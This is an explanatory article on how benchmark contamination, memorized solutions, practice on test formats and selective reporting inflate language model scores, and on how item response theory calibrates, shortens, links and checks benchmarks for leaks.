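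The "realistic" rate is also too high for MuSR. It comes from simple Python exercises, whereas the post-training data contained no natural equivalents of MuSR puzzles. The experiment shows what would happen if MuSR puzzles were as common in that data as beginners' coding problems.

Rewording the problems wiped out the gain from training on MATH, while training on MuSR helped with entirely new puzzles. Differences between the models probably explain much of this contrast. Those trained on MATH were at least 20 times smaller and could solve practically none of the problems, so they could score only by memorizing. The MuSR models could already solve more than half of the puzzles, and they learned from the training examples how to work through the rest.

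The proportions were fairly similar, at 2% of the training text for the jump on MATH and 5% of the examples for MuSR, but Spiesberger and colleagues added their material at the end, so no later training diluted it. A few stray copies early in training are therefore unlikely to raise the scores of today's large models much. Many equivalents of test questions in the last stages are a more serious concern, particularly as developers now generate much of the data for those stages by rewriting existing problems.

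A score that comes from training on common tasks doesn't show how a model will handle an unfamiliar one. Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection that users may not care how far the learning generalizes if developers can train models on every common task. That is reasonable for users whose work resembles the training data.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of coding ability for about 18 months. OpenAI created it in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and kept 500 that seemed fair. By early 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

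#### Faulty tests

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5%).** These reject correct solutions that don't match an unstated detail. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions.
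- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%).** These check for things the task didn't ask for. One description covers a single bug, but its tests also check the fixes for two others.
- **Other faults (5.1%).**

The 59.4% covers only the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 often failed them, and faulty tasks are more common in that group. That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, but o3 solved those consistently, which suggests that few of their tests reject good solutions.

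If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The record was already 80.9%, so further gains would increasingly have to come from tasks that a model can pass only by guessing or remembering a hidden requirement.

#### Memorized solutions

OpenAI found signs that its model GPT-5.2 was solving some tasks from memory. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6 points to its benchmark score. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django, the software in question, had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

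OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, changing its approach over 15 turns to draw out details they shouldn't have known. All three had memorized at least some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a short fragment of its description.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment word for word.
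- Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and its fix from little more than the task's ID.

These examples prove exposure, but OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model could recite or how much its score would fall without them. The 31 tasks give a rough idea for GPT-5.2, although some of those successes may have been good guesses. Removing the benchmark from the training data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the fixes are now part of popular open-source software. Any model that has learned current Django code, for example, has learned some of the answers.

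#### The replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead because its models had memorized less of it and none could recite a complete fix. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Its AI-assisted review had found 200 broken tasks, and its human reviewers had found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which classified 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable as written.

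The best score on those public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The human reviewers judged 9.4% of the benchmark too easy, mainly because the tests let incomplete fixes pass. About another 25% of the tasks were broken in other ways, mostly by overly strict tests or missing instructions. A model that failed all of that 25% could score at most about 75%, so if the reviewers were right, the best model must have passed some of those tasks by guessing or remembering what the instructions left out.

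Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 in April included a footnote about evidence of memorization on SWE-bench Pro, and that Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.7 included a similar footnote about SWE-bench Verified and Pro. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail containing the results of manual reviews, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI's two audits didn't meet this standard because the company published its findings without identifying the tasks it had judged faulty.

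### Practice on the same kind of task

A model can improve at a benchmark without seeing any of its items or their equivalents. Developers include question-and-answer examples in the training data, or choose the mix of data that gives the best benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct way to do this, ranking documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeping the top 10%.

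Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this practice matters. They compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe such methods in their reports. To allow for the amount of computing used in training, they fitted this formula to the models' accuracy:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + δN

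Here r is the accuracy from guessing, C is the amount of compute, and c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so δ is how much higher newer models score than older ones with the same compute. The difference was 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and 19 points on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same examples, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' lead became too small to distinguish from zero.

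Two further experiments support practice as the explanation. In the first, fine-tuning only the older models put them about as far ahead of their original versions as the newer models had been, and giving all the models the same training removed that lead. The second changed the format of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no lead when the evaluator compared the probability the model assigned to each possible answer, but they gained one when the same questions were presented with lettered options. On MMLU, switching away from lettered options made the lead disappear. The newer models were therefore better at answering multiple-choice questions, but didn't necessarily have more knowledge.

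Some apparently sudden jumps in ability may reflect the point at which a model learns the test's format. After the older models had trained on 64,000 practice examples, they needed about a seventeenth as much computing to begin scoring above chance on MMLU as they did without that practice.

#### Giving every model the same preparation

Since nobody can reliably detect or prevent practice on the test task, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest giving every model the same practice before the test. They compare such practice to high-altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

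This changes the rankings considerably. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved 7.7 places on average and 21 at most. On MMLU, they moved 4.8 places on average and 16 at most. Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers, regards rankings as one of the most important things benchmarks provide, so these shifts matter more to him than whether a particular score is a few points too high. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

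If unequal practice distorts rankings, giving every model the same practice should make benchmarks agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. With equal practice, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks ordered 88% of model pairs the same way on average, up from 76%.

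Preparing models equally before a test changes what the score measures. Suppose one model can already solve school mathematics problems and another could learn to with 600,000 examples. They may tie after equal preparation, but the first is the better choice for someone who wants to use a model today. Zhang and colleagues agree that direct testing is still useful for judging a model as it is, and present equal preparation as a measure of its potential. Equal scores after so much training may also mean that the training taught the skill itself, in which case the newer models' original lead reflected a real difference in skill.

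The score also depends on which practice material is used. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on four sets of 1,000 reasoning examples, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the set. Many benchmarks have no suitable training set.

Wang and Heckel therefore developed a method that needs only one question with a known answer. The model first trains on that question to learn the format. It then attempts each of the benchmark's other questions many times, and the training rewards it for agreeing with its own most common answer. This second stage doesn't use the correct answers.

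They applied the method to a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and to several versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. The fine-tuned versions' reported lead over the original averaged 27 points, but it almost vanished after all the models received the same preparation. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's solutions and kept its lead. This suggests that equal preparation doesn't erase every difference between models.

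The method deals with earlier exposure by exposing each model to the test questions, so Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting. They trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, and scores on the two halves were nearly the same. But the MuSR results show that similar scores on seen and unseen items can't rule out learning that is specific to one benchmark.

### Selective reporting

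Even if the training data contains no test questions, a developer can raise a published score by testing many versions of a model and reporting the best one. If the versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five will score about 2.3 points too high on average, the best of ten 3.1 points and the best of twenty 3.7 points. On a new test, the chosen version would on average score no higher than the others.

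*Which leakage types actually matter?* compared several ways test data can influence results, using simpler kinds of machine learning than language models on 2,047 datasets. Picking the best run by its test results inflated scores the most, by 0.04 on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Language model developers test differently, so the size of the effect may differ for them, but they have the same incentive to pick the best run.

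Companies can also choose which benchmarks to publish and which models to compare. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no results for competitors and no details of the tasks, so nobody outside the company can check whether the benchmark is fair or whether OpenAI had others that showed less progress.

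Disclosure about training data is just as patchy. *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* reviewed 30 models and found that the developers of only nine had either published figures on how much test data was in the training data or released the training data so that others could check.

### Fresh, rewritten and hidden items

A developer can try to remove the test from the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 benchmark items for matching text, near-duplicates and similar meaning. That is about 5 million pairs, which is manageable, but checking trillions of tokens of web text as carefully would take far more computation. Outsiders usually can't check the training data at all. Evaluators therefore tend to change the test instead.

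Fresh test items are the best protection against exact copies in the training data. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects dated programming problems, so an evaluator can use only those published after a model's training data ended. But a new problem may be equivalent to an old one, and fresh items don't correct for differences in how much models have trained on similar problems. They also become old quickly, and if their replacements are harder or easier, scores from different periods aren't comparable.

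Rewriting test items takes little effort and exposes memorized text, as it did on MATH. It is much less useful for detecting training on equivalent items, because a rewritten item is itself an equivalent of the original, and a model that has trained on many equivalents will probably pass it too. A sharp drop on rewritten items is therefore strong evidence of memorization, provided the new versions are no harder, but a steady score doesn't prove that the training data was clean.

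Hidden test items protect against both copies in the training data and deliberate tuning for as long as they stay hidden, though good models can still saturate them. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark built from companies' private code. The best score was 38.8%, by Claude Fable 5.1. This is far below typical scores on SWE-bench Verified, but the tasks may be harder. There are also only ten tasks. If a model always solved some of them and never solved the others, the standard error would be about 15 points, however many times the evaluators repeated the test.

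Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Outside engineers could audit SWE-bench Pro's public tasks because they could read them. With a hidden benchmark, users must trust that its owner has checked the tests equally well and that no developer has had access to them. A compromise is to keep the current items secret and publish them for inspection once new ones replace them.

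## How do calibrated items separate ability from difficulty?

Item response theory can show whether a model scored lower on new items because they were harder. Evaluators first have to calibrate the items, which means estimating each item's difficulty from the results of many models.

### Comparing scores on different tests

Suppose model A gets 60% right on a test whose items all have a difficulty of −1, and model B gets 40% right on a test whose items all have a difficulty of 1.5. Under the simple response curve, ability is the difficulty plus the log-odds of success:

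θ = b + ln(p/(1 − p))

| Model | Score | Item difficulty | Log-odds of success | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| B | 40% | 1.5 | −0.4 | 1.1 |

B has the lower score but the higher ability. The curve predicts that if the models swapped tests, A would score about 11% and B about 89%. With 50 items in each test, the 1.7-logit gap in ability has a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

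The same reasoning applies to categories within one benchmark. *GIM* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, therefore compares categories by estimated ability instead of average score.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The item difficulties come from a table of every model's mark on every item. If an item's column contains mostly wrong answers, the item could be hard or the models could be weak. Comparing two items' columns removes this ambiguity because the same models answered both.

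Take two items and look only at the models that solved exactly one of them. If a model's answers are independent once its ability is fixed, the odds that it solved item 1 and not item 2 are:

e^(θ − b₁) / e^(θ − b₂) = e^(b₂ − b₁)

If a model solves exactly one of two items, its ability doesn't affect the odds of which one it solved, assuming its chance of success follows the Rasch curve. Suppose 100 models each solved only one of the two, with 73 solving item 1 and 27 solving item 2. The odds are about 2.7 to 1, so item 2 is about one logit harder, whether the models were strong or weak. In the same way, the items that only one of two models solved show the gap between the models' abilities. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Learning* credits Georg Rasch with the general version, which estimates all the difficulties without estimating any abilities.

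Another common method estimates abilities and difficulties together by repeated adjustment. Suppose a test has ten items of difficulty −1 and ten of difficulty 1, and a model solves 12 of the 20. An ability of 0 predicts 10 correct answers and an ability of 0.5 predicts 11.95, so the estimate ends up just above 0.5. The method adjusts item difficulties in the same way, lowering an item's difficulty if more models solved it than their abilities predict. The adjustments continue until the predicted and actual totals match for every model and every item.

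This joint method is biased on short tests, because each extra model adds another unknown ability to estimate from a few answers. In the two-item example, it would put the gap at two logits instead of one, however many models took part. Stanford AIMS Lab considers the bias small on tests with more than about 100 items. For shorter tests, statisticians often use marginal estimation, which assumes that abilities follow a bell curve and averages over it. Models' abilities may not follow such a curve, and Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI results often differ from the human test data for which the standard methods were designed.

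If a model solves all 20 items on a test, its ability has no best finite estimate, because a higher estimate always makes a perfect score more likely. A common solution is to add a prior, which is an assumption about where abilities usually lie. If all 20 items have a difficulty of 0 and the prior is a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is about 2.1. Centering the prior on 1 instead raises the estimate to about 2.5, even though the answers are the same.

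The prior can greatly affect an ability estimate. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) studied a related curve whose ability scale has fixed endpoints. Changing the reference population moved one test taker's estimate by 69% of the spread in estimates, although the items stayed the same.

#### Choosing the zero

The results can't determine where the scale's zero should be. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference θ − b unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero, which they can do by setting the average ability or the average difficulty to 0, or by giving one model or item a fixed value.

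The choice of zero point matters when new models are added. Suppose ten models have an average ability of 0 and ten newer models average 2 on the same scale. If the researchers reset the average of all 20 to 0, every older model's estimated ability falls by 1, although none has changed. Fixing one model's ability avoids this. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which compares 733 model versions, sets the ability of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to 0.

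### Discrimination and guessing

The three-parameter curve lets items differ in steepness and allows for guessing:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

The discrimination a sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The guessing floor c is the chance of success for a model with very low ability. Setting a to 1 and c to 0 gives the simple curve.

| Discrimination a | Guessing floor c | Chance of success half a unit below the item's difficulty | Half a unit above |
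|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 44% | 56% |
| 1 | 0 | 38% | 62% |
| 2 | 0 | 27% | 73% |
| 1 | 25% | 53% | 72% |

An item with a discrimination of 2 separates the two models well, while one with a discrimination of 0.5 barely does. Low discrimination can also signal a bad item. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many low-discrimination items had wrong answer keys. With a guessing floor, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds more than half the time, or 62.5% of the time if the floor is 25%.

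#### Which correct answers count most

When items differ in discrimination, the ability estimate depends on which items a model solves as well as how many. If c is 0, each correct answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, so a model that solves only an item with a discrimination of 2 gets a higher estimate than one that solves only an item with a discrimination of 0.5.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Two models both scored 83.3%, but their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6. The first did better on the hard items and the second on the easy ones. Li and colleagues explain that solving hard items is stronger evidence of high ability.

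When two models answer the same items, however, a correct answer earns no extra credit under these curves just because the item is hard. The first model's estimate is higher because the hard items it solved also had higher discrimination. A guessing floor reduces the credit for solving an item far above a model's ability, since the correct answer was probably a lucky guess.

#### Choosing the unit

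Discrimination also makes the unit of the scale arbitrary. If every ability and difficulty doubles and every discrimination halves, a(θ − b) stays the same. Researchers usually set the unit to one standard deviation of ability among the models used for calibration. The unit is then no longer a logit, because a one-unit gap between two models is two logits on an item with a discrimination of 2 and half a logit on an item with a discrimination of 0.5.

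Statisticians disagree about whether to allow a more flexible curve, whose steepness can vary from item to item. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, one school keeps only items that fit the simple curve, because only then does a gap in ability mean the same thing on every item. The other school argues that discarding items to make the curves equally steep wastes information about which items separate models best. The more flexible curve is usually good enough for ranking models or choosing items, but it offers weaker support for a claim that one model's lead is exactly twice another's.

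### Putting two tests on one scale

Suppose researchers calibrate an old test in one year and a new test in the next, using a different set of models each time. Each scale has its own zero, so an ability of 1 on the old scale isn't the same as an ability of 1 on the new one. If the tests share some items, called anchor items, the researchers can use them to connect the scales.

Suppose the anchor items have an average difficulty of 1.0 on the old scale and 0.4 on the new one. If the items themselves haven't changed, the new scale's numbers are 0.6 too low. Adding 0.6 to every new ability and difficulty puts them on the old scale, a step statisticians call linking. A new model's ability of 0.9 then becomes 1.5.

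If the units also differ, the researchers must rescale the new values before shifting them. Suppose the anchor items' difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.2 on the old scale and 0.8 on the new one. The researchers multiply the new values by 1.2/0.8, or 1.5, which raises the anchor items' average to 0.6, and then add 0.4 to reach 1.0. The new model's ability of 0.9 becomes 1.75. They also divide each new discrimination by 1.5 so that the predictions don't change.

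Two scales with the same units can be linked with only one anchor item. *Rating the Raters* (2026) used one rating question, about a comment's sentiment, to put human and AI ratings of comments on a common scale. But a single anchor makes the link imprecise. If each calibration misjudges an item's difficulty by a typical 0.3 logits, the estimated shift between the scales has a standard error of 0.42 logits with one anchor and 0.09 with 20. An error in the shift changes all the new models' ability estimates by the same amount, so it affects every comparison between a new model and an old one but not comparisons among the new models. Adding unshared items to the new test doesn't reduce this error.

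Some anchor items are also better than others. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) gives more weight to anchors with more responses and chooses the link that best matches the anchors' whole response curves. Anchors whose difficulty has really changed do more damage. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) explains that they can distort the common scale and make sound items look faulty.

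#### Alternatives to linking

Researchers can also re-estimate everything from the old and new results together, or keep the anchor items' old values and estimate only the new items and models.

| Method | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the new test separately, then link it | The old estimates don't change | Any error in the link affects every new estimate |
| Estimate all the results together | Every result helps to estimate the scale | The old estimates change, and each update costs more |
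| Keep the anchor items' old values | The old estimates don't change, and the new ones need no shift | Errors in the old values stay in the scale |

*Growing Pains* argues for the third method when a collection of benchmarks keeps growing. Earlier systems for language models re-estimated everything after each addition, so an ability estimate published one year wasn't comparable with one published the next. *Growing Pains* instead chooses a representative set of items from each new dataset and holds their values fixed from then on. Estimating everything together suits a one-off study better, since nobody needs the old numbers to stay the same.

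Models can also link two tests that share no items. If the same models take both tests, researchers can line up the scales by matching those models' abilities. Li and colleagues did this to make calibration faster. They divided the 5,600 items they had kept from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, into 50 groups. They calibrated each group separately, then linked the groups through the 3,467 models that had answered all the items. This kind of link is much easier with AI models than with people, few of whom could answer so many questions. The method works only if the models and the setup stay the same across the tests.

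### How precisely an item measures ability

An item that a model is almost certain to get right reveals little about its ability. Statisticians call the precision that an item contributes at a given ability its information. Without guessing, the formula is:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

An item's information about a model's ability is highest when that ability equals the item's difficulty, which gives the model a 50% chance of success. The information of a whole test is the sum of the information from its items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of that sum.

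This table assumes a discrimination of 1 and no guessing. The last column gives the number of such items needed to reach a standard error of 0.3.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 45 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 57 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 106 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 246 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 630 |

Measuring a model whose ability is four logits above the items' difficulty takes 14 times as many items as measuring a well-matched model with the same precision. The same is true when the items are four logits too hard.

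Doubling an item's discrimination quadruples its information where ability equals difficulty, but increases it only near that point. When ability is two units above or below difficulty, an item with a discrimination of 2 is less informative than one with a discrimination of 1, because its curve has already flattened.

Guessing reduces the information an item gives about a model's ability, especially for weak models. If a guess has a 25% chance of being correct, an item gives 40% less information about a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty than it would without guessing. For a model two units weaker, it gives about 74% less, because a correct answer is more likely to be luck.

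### Choosing items for each model

Adaptive testing uses the answers so far to choose the next item. Educational testers developed the method for people, and Li and colleagues adapted it for language models in a system called ATLAS. It follows these steps:

1. Start with an estimated ability of 0 and ask the item whose difficulty is closest to it.
2. Update the estimate after the model answers.
3. Find the five unused items with the most information at the new estimate, and ask one of them at random.
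4. Repeat until the standard error falls below a chosen limit, with at least 30 items and at most 500.

A correct answer usually leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one. The random choice in the third step keeps the system from using the same few items for everybody. Hofmann and colleagues' Fluid Benchmarking always picks the most informative item and usually stops after a fixed number of items.

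Matching item difficulty to a model's ability has a limited effect on how many items a test needs. If all items have a discrimination of 1 and their difficulties are spread evenly from −3 to 3, a random item gives, on average, about 60% of the maximum information about a model with an ability of 0. Perfect matching would therefore require about 40% fewer items for that model, and about two thirds fewer for a model with an ability of 3. Larger reductions can come from choosing items with high discrimination, or simply from using fewer items, since many benchmarks have far more than a reasonably precise score requires.

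*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of short tests, points out some drawbacks. An adaptive test takes more rounds, because the system has to mark each answer before choosing the next item. Models also answer different questions, so comparisons between them depend more on the calibrated values being right. The chosen items may also include too few questions on some subjects that the full benchmark covers.

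### What short tests can reproduce

tinyBenchmarks, which Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, isn't adaptive. It groups items with similar estimated properties and picks representatives, giving every model the same 100 or so items per benchmark. These predict the full score to within about 2 percentage points on average. Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, doubted that its calibration was sound, because it estimated up to 15 abilities per model from only 395 models.

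The short test metabench was built using results from more than 5,000 models on six benchmarks, treating each benchmark as measuring one ability. For each benchmark, metabench tried 10,000 random subsets of items and kept the subset of 350 that best predicted the full score. It then fitted response curves to those items and selected the ones that were informative across the whole range of abilities, which left 858 of the original 28,632 items. Full scores estimated from these items were typically off by 1.24 percentage points for a single benchmark and 0.58 points for the average of all six.

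With 200 items or fewer per benchmark, the median random subset predicted the full score with a typical error below 3 points. Many items are therefore redundant if the aim is only to predict the overall score of models similar to those already tested.

#### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann and colleagues calibrated the same six benchmarks on 102 models. They then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 points during training. To check validity, they used each model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that is supposed to measure the same capability. They also measured how much the results varied from one point in training to the next.

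The table separates the effect of the response curve from that of adaptive selection. Lower figures are better.

| Method | Places off in rank, 10 items | Places off, 100 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct on random items | 20.0 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 19.8 |
| Estimated ability from random items | 14.1 | 10.6 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| Estimated ability from adaptive items | 10.1 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

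With 100 items, estimating ability accounted for most of the improvement in rank, and choosing items adaptively accounted for most of the reduction in fluctuation. Adaptive tests also almost never included items with wrong answer keys. On MMLU, with 100 items per test, such an item appeared about once in every 100 adaptive tests, compared with three times in every four random tests.

Fluid Benchmarking improved on earlier short tests mainly in stability. With the same number of items, metabench was 8.7 places off on average and Fluid Benchmarking 8.6, but metabench's results fluctuated more than three times as much. Stability matters to a developer who wants to know whether a model is still improving. During the last 30% of one training run, the percentage correct on HellaSwag stayed roughly flat while the estimated ability kept rising.

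The number of items needed also changed during training. One test that stopped as soon as its result was precise enough used around 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. A test of fixed length would use more items than necessary early on or give an imprecise result midway through.

Predicting how models rank on a second benchmark is a better check than reproducing their scores on the first. But models improve at many things during training, so a good prediction doesn't show that both benchmarks measure the capability they are named after.

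#### ATLAS

Li and colleagues calibrated their system, ATLAS, on more than 3,000 models and tested it on several hundred others. It estimated ability on HellaSwag from an average of 41 items, with an average error of 0.157 compared with the estimate from all 5,600. They also used each model's estimated ability to predict its chance of success on the items it had not been asked, and combined these predictions with its actual answers to estimate its full score.

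| Benchmark | Average items in ATLAS | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random items | Score error, ATLAS | Score error, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 points | 2.6 points |
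| ARC | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 points | 2.9 points |

ATLAS estimated ability at least as well as 100 random items did, and with fewer items. It was no better at recovering the full score, and on GSM8K it was clearly worse. ATLAS cut 5,600 items to 41, but 100 random items would have done nearly as well for someone who only wanted the percentage.

The errors were also larger than the stopping rule suggests. The tests were set to stop at a standard error of 0.1, which should give an average error of about 0.08, but the average error was nearly twice that on three of the five benchmarks. Some of the difference may arise because the researchers used another estimation method for the full set of items. Poorly fitting response curves may also contribute, because the standard error formula assumes that the curves fit perfectly.

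Models' ability estimates and percentages correct were closely correlated, at 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.96 on HellaSwag. Li and colleagues emphasize that 23% to 31% of models moved more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of by percentage correct, but ten places is a small move in a ranking of thousands. The choice of measure therefore matters mostly for models with similar scores.

Adaptive testing may also make safety evaluations cheaper. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a 2026 forum post, reports results that agree with an earlier finding that adaptive tests can recover full model rankings on safety benchmarks at a cost at least 80% lower.

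#### PSN-IRT

In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted short tests that agree with people's preferences between models. Their method, PSN-IRT, uses one neural network to estimate the models' abilities and another to estimate each item's difficulty, discrimination, guessing floor and ceiling. They applied it to 12 models and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, then selected the 1,000 most informative items.

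For the stronger models, the ranking on those 1,000 items, 2% of the full set, had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.90 with a ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.24 for the full set. The gain is impressive, but the evidence is thin because the figures imply that the comparison covered only seven models, or 21 pairs. If there were no ties, the short test ordered 20 of those pairs the same way as the human voters did, compared with 13 for the full set.

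With weaker models included, the correlation rose only from 0.64 to 0.69, a gain of one pair out of 45. If both comparisons used the same 1,000 items, the short test must have misplaced some weak models that the full set ranked correctly. Items that are informative about strong models often reveal little about weak ones.

The calibration also uses very little data, with only 12 right or wrong answers to estimate four properties of each item. Zhou and colleagues found that their estimates changed little when they trained on random subsets of the items, but this doesn't show that the estimates would be similar with other models.

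#### Limits of a good reproduction

A short test is least reliable for a model much stronger than those used to calibrate it. Hofmann and colleagues point out that if no calibration model solved an item, it gets the maximum difficulty. All such items are therefore rated the same, and an adaptive test can't rank them by difficulty. They recommend updating the calibration regularly with results from new models.

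A short test that exactly reproduces a full benchmark's scores also reproduces their errors. If contamination adds 10 points to a model's full score, its short-test score will also be 10 points too high. A good fit to the response curve doesn't solve this. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a coding benchmark taken from public sources, where the results can fit a single scale very well even though the scale measures how much the models have memorized.

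## When does calibration give the wrong answer?

Calibration attributes a model's results to its ability and the items' difficulty. If the model has seen some of the items before, the extra correct answers distort the estimate of its ability, the estimate of the items' difficulty, or both.

### A leak that looks like ability

Suppose a leak raises a model's log-odds of success by the same amount, δ, on every item. Under the simple response curve, its log-odds on an item of difficulty b are then:

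θ − b + δ = (θ + δ) − b

The left side describes a model of ability θ that has seen the test, and the right side describes an abler model that hasn't. These are the chances of success when the leak is worth one logit:

| Item difficulty | Ability 0, no leak | Ability 0, with the leak | Ability 1, no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 88% | 88% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 50% |

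The last two columns are identical, so more items of the same kind, more runs or a better estimation method can't show which explanation is true.

Memorization seldom helps equally on every item. A leak raises the ability estimate by roughly its average effect across the items, so it can be detected only from the differences between items.

A change in the test setup can also look like a change in ability. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) combined MMLU results from two leaderboards. One recorded the probability each model gave to the right option, and the other recorded only whether each answer was right. Estimated abilities differed systematically between the two leaderboards. Some models appeared on both, and without that overlap the shift would have looked like a difference in ability between two groups of models.

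To separate the effect of a leak from ability, an evaluator needs clean items, which the model can't have seen. The evaluator also needs to know how hard the clean items are relative to the suspect ones, based on models that had seen neither set. If a model's estimated ability is 0 logits on the clean items and 1 logit on the suspect ones, the leak added about one logit. With 100 well-matched items in each set, the standard error of that difference is about 0.3 logits. A leak that added half a logit, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 62%, would only just be statistically significant with about 120 items in each set.

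Clean items that resemble the suspect ones are hard to find. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sets a strict standard for them. Without a leak, someone who read an item shouldn't be able to guess which set it came from. Randomly withholding half of the items before training meets this standard exactly. A twin benchmark, written to match the original, can come close. GSM1k, for example, matches GSM8K in human solve rate, number of steps and size of answers. Questions written after a model's training usually fail the standard because their topics and vocabulary differ. Braun notes that most benchmarks have no suitable twin.

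Braun needed such sets for a method that looks for signs of memorization inside the model. The method found none, even in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, so it can't yet replace clean items.

### When anchor items leak

Linking treats a change in the anchor items' average difficulty as a difference between the zero points of the old and new scales. Suppose the scales already agree, but four of the ten anchor items have leaked to the new models and each look 1.5 logits easier. The average difficulty of the ten items falls by 4 × 1.5/10, or 0.6 logits. Linking then wrongly adds 0.6 logits to every new ability and difficulty.

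Every new model's estimated ability is now 0.6 logits too high. If a new model has a 50% chance of solving an item, the old scale predicts 65%. This exaggerates the new models' improvement over the old ones. The unshared items on the new test also look 0.6 logits too hard, so the error carries over to any later test linked through them. Five yearly links with the same error would add three logits of false progress.

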